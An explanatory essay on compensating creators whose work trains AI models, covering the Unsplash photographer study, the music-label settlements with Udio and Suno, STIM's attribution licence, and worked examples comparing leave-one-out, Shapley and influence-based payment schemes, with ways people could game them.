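In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), Christian Peukert and colleagues compared photographers with and without pictures in the dataset, before and after its release. Comparing the change in each group filters out anything that affected the whole site, such as the pandemic. Photographers in the dataset uploaded about 37 per cent less than they otherwise would have. For example, if the other photographers had gone from 100 uploads a month to 80, those in the dataset would have gone from 100 to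 about 50.

The photographers' new pictures were also less varied and less novel, so a future training set would lose quality as well as files. Professional and successful photographers cut back more than amateurs did. Training sets similarly lose a disproportionate share of their best sources when popular websites block crawlers.

Commercial image generators did not exist in 2020, and photographers on Unsplash had no sales to lose, since their pictures were free. They were apparently reacting to the use itself, or to what they feared would come of it. The comparison relies on the two groups having been on similar paths before the release. Unsplash did not choose the pictures at random, and photographers whose work it chose may have differed in ways that affected their later uploads.

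The study cannot separate the effect of not being paid from the effect of not being given a choice. A photographer who resents being included without warning might be satisfied with four cents a picture, or might find it insulting. Either way, a platform that trains on its contributors' work without asking them risks reducing the supply of work that makes its data valuable.

### What the record labels got from Udio and Suno

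Unlike Firefly's developer, the makers of music generators trained their models first and licensed recordings later. Udio and Suno, two American start-ups, generate complete songs from written descriptions. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued both for copying recordings to train their models. Suno acknowledged in court that its training data included tens of millions of recordings, and argued that training on them was fair use.

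Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno at the end of the year. The companies did not publish the amounts, so these deals are as opaque as OpenAI's deals with newspapers.

| Deal | New service | Existing service |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio, October 2025 | A subscription platform planned for 2026, trained on licensed music | Stayed open, but users could no longer download their songs |
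| Warner and Udio, November 2025 | The same platform, with Warner's catalogue added | As above |
| Warner and Suno, November 2025 | Licensed models planned for 2026 | Suno would retire its older models once the new ones arrived |

Suno agreed with the record labels to replace its models trained on unlicensed recordings, whereas Anthropic's settlement with book authors required it to destroy pirated files but not to replace its models. Training new models from scratch on licensed data is the surest way to remove the effects of the unlicensed data.

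Udio switched off downloads as soon as it settled with Universal, and after an outcry it gave users 48 hours to save what they had made. Keeping songs inside the service makes it possible to count and filter them, which a label needs if it is to be paid by use. But millions of songs from the older models were already elsewhere, including on streaming services. A developer that later trains on a music catalogue may train on these songs without knowing it, much as Firefly was trained on Midjourney images.

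Warner said that its artists and songwriters could opt in to the use of their names, voices and compositions in new AI music. Whether a musician can keep her old recordings out of the training data depends on her contract, and in many recording contracts the label owns the recordings. These deals don't cover independent musicians, who have no share in the settlements even if their recordings helped to train the older models.

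### STIM's licence and its attribution requirement

The Swedish collecting society STIM, which represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, launched a licence for AI training in September 2025. Developers pay licence fees and a share of their revenue. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make songs for friends or fans.

Unlike the text licences in Britain and America, STIM's licence requires the developer to use third-party attribution technology. The first supplier is Sureel, which estimates how much particular works influenced each song a model generates. These estimates are meant to allow royalties to be paid to the rightsholders of those works.

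Equal shares or payments weighted by popularity could not do that. If the estimates are good, STIM's members would have the traceability that no European disclosure summary provides, and developers would have to keep their training files organised. The licence is narrower than a label's deal, however, because STIM handles compositions, meaning melody and words. A developer that trains on commercial recordings also needs permission from their owners.

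### Three ways to measure a song's contribution

Data attribution means estimating how much particular training items affected a model or one of its outputs. Suppose a small music model trains on three songs, A, B and C, and a panel scores how well it writes folk tunes. A and B are similar ballads, so either teaches the model most of what the other would. C is a sea shanty. The developer has $90 to share out.

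| Songs in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A only, or B only | 60 |
| C only | 20 |
| A and B | 70 |
| A and C, or B and C | 80 |
| A, B and C | 90 |

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. The developer removes one song, retrains the model and measures how far the score falls. Without A the score drops from 90 to 80, so A is worth 10. B is also worth 10, and C is worth 20. If the developer divides the $90 in those proportions, C gets $45 and the ballads get $22.50 each. That looks wrong, because a ballad on its own raised the score three times as much as the shanty did. Each ballad gets little credit because the model can learn much of the same material from the other one.

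Shapley shares, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, deal with this by averaging over every order in which the songs could have joined the training data. There are six orders for three songs:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 60 | 20 |
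| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **20** |

The shares add up to 90, so A and B each get $35 and C gets $20. The ballads split the credit for what the model can learn from either of them. Dividing the money this fairly requires many models, because the developer needs a score for every possible combination of songs. Three songs have eight combinations, counting the empty one, and thirty songs have more than a billion.

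Influence estimates avoid retraining. During training, each song pushes the model's parameters in some direction, which mathematicians call its gradient. A song that pushed the model towards a given output gets credit for it. The usual formula estimates how much worse the model would be at producing the output if a song had been absent:

influence ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(output) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(song)

Here *n* is the number of training items, the two *g* terms are the gradients for the output and the song, and *H* describes how sharply the model's error changes as its parameters move. *H* is too big to calculate for a large model, so researchers approximate it. Even a perfect influence estimate would approximate the leave-one-out answer, so using it to set payments would underpay the two ballads in the same way.

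### Are the estimates accurate enough to pay people?

The standard test of an attribution method is to remove some of the training data, retrain and check whether the method predicted the change. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom came close to perfect predictions when they removed a small part of the data. Their models were modest in size, and the method has to work back through the entire training run for each output it explains. A music service that generates millions of songs a day could not do that for every song.

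Methods that need less computation have done much worse on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence estimates performed poorly in most of the tasks they tried. This is partly because the approximations can detect little of how fine-tuning changes a model's parameters.

There is also disagreement about what attribution should measure. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google traced an 8-billion-parameter model's factual predictions back to a corpus of 160 billion tokens. Their influence method was better at finding passages that had changed the model's predictions, while keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. The two kinds of passage aligned more closely as models grew, but a royalty scheme would still have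 to choose which kind of contribution to pay for. Most songwriters would probably expect to be paid when a generated song resembles theirs, even if some obscure recording had a larger effect on the model's parameters.

The effect of a single song is also hard to measure. Training involves chance, such as the order in which a model processes its data, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Removing one song from millions usually changes the model by less than that difference. A payment to one songwriter for one output would then mostly reflect chance, although errors might average out over a year of royalties.

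*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, proposes paying Shapley shares to copyright owners instead of individual works, which keeps the calculation manageable. With three record companies, a developer would need to compare only eight combinations of their catalogues. This is a practical way to divide a fee between Universal, Sony and Warner, but it leaves each company to decide how to pay thousands of musicians, for whom the same calculation would be impossible. The most accurate measurements would therefore go to the parties that already have the most bargaining power.

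### Gaming the payments

Payment rules also affect what people upload. Shutterstock pays by volume, which rewards uploading many similar pictures, and image generators have made those almost free to produce. Adobe bases its bonus on licences sold, and warns in its guidance that contributors who inflate their download figures may lose the bonus and their accounts.

Shapley shares also have a weakness, because an owner can raise them by uploading duplicates. If the owner of ballad A uploads a second copy under another title, the score stays at 90, since the model learns nothing new from it. But the credit that the ballads share now splits three ways. The two copies of A together get $43.33 instead of $35, and B falls from $35 to $26.67, so the owner gains $8.33 at a competitor's expense. Removing duplicates would stop this crude version, but a re-recording at a different speed might get through.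 Under leave-one-out, the owner would get nothing for either copy, because removing just one would not change the score.

Influence estimates are open to more technical attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues altered images and text slightly to attract more credit. An attacker who knew roughly what the developer's data looked like could at least triple their payment. Another attack needed only the ability to query the model. It exploited attribution methods' tendency to score unusual items highly, and raised payments by 185 to 643 per cent. A musician could similarly add strange noises that listeners would barely notice, which would distort the royalties and lower the quality of the training data.

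Developers can also gain from how influence is measured. A developer that pays a rate for each measured influence saves money if the method finds less of it, whereas one that owes a fixed share of revenue gains nothing by favouring one songwriter over another. Songwriters who suspect undercounting cannot repeat the calculation, because they would need the model, the training files and a great deal of computing power. STIM's requirement that another company supply the technology helps with this conflict of interest, provided that STIM can also test the results, for instance by planting songs whose influence it already knows.
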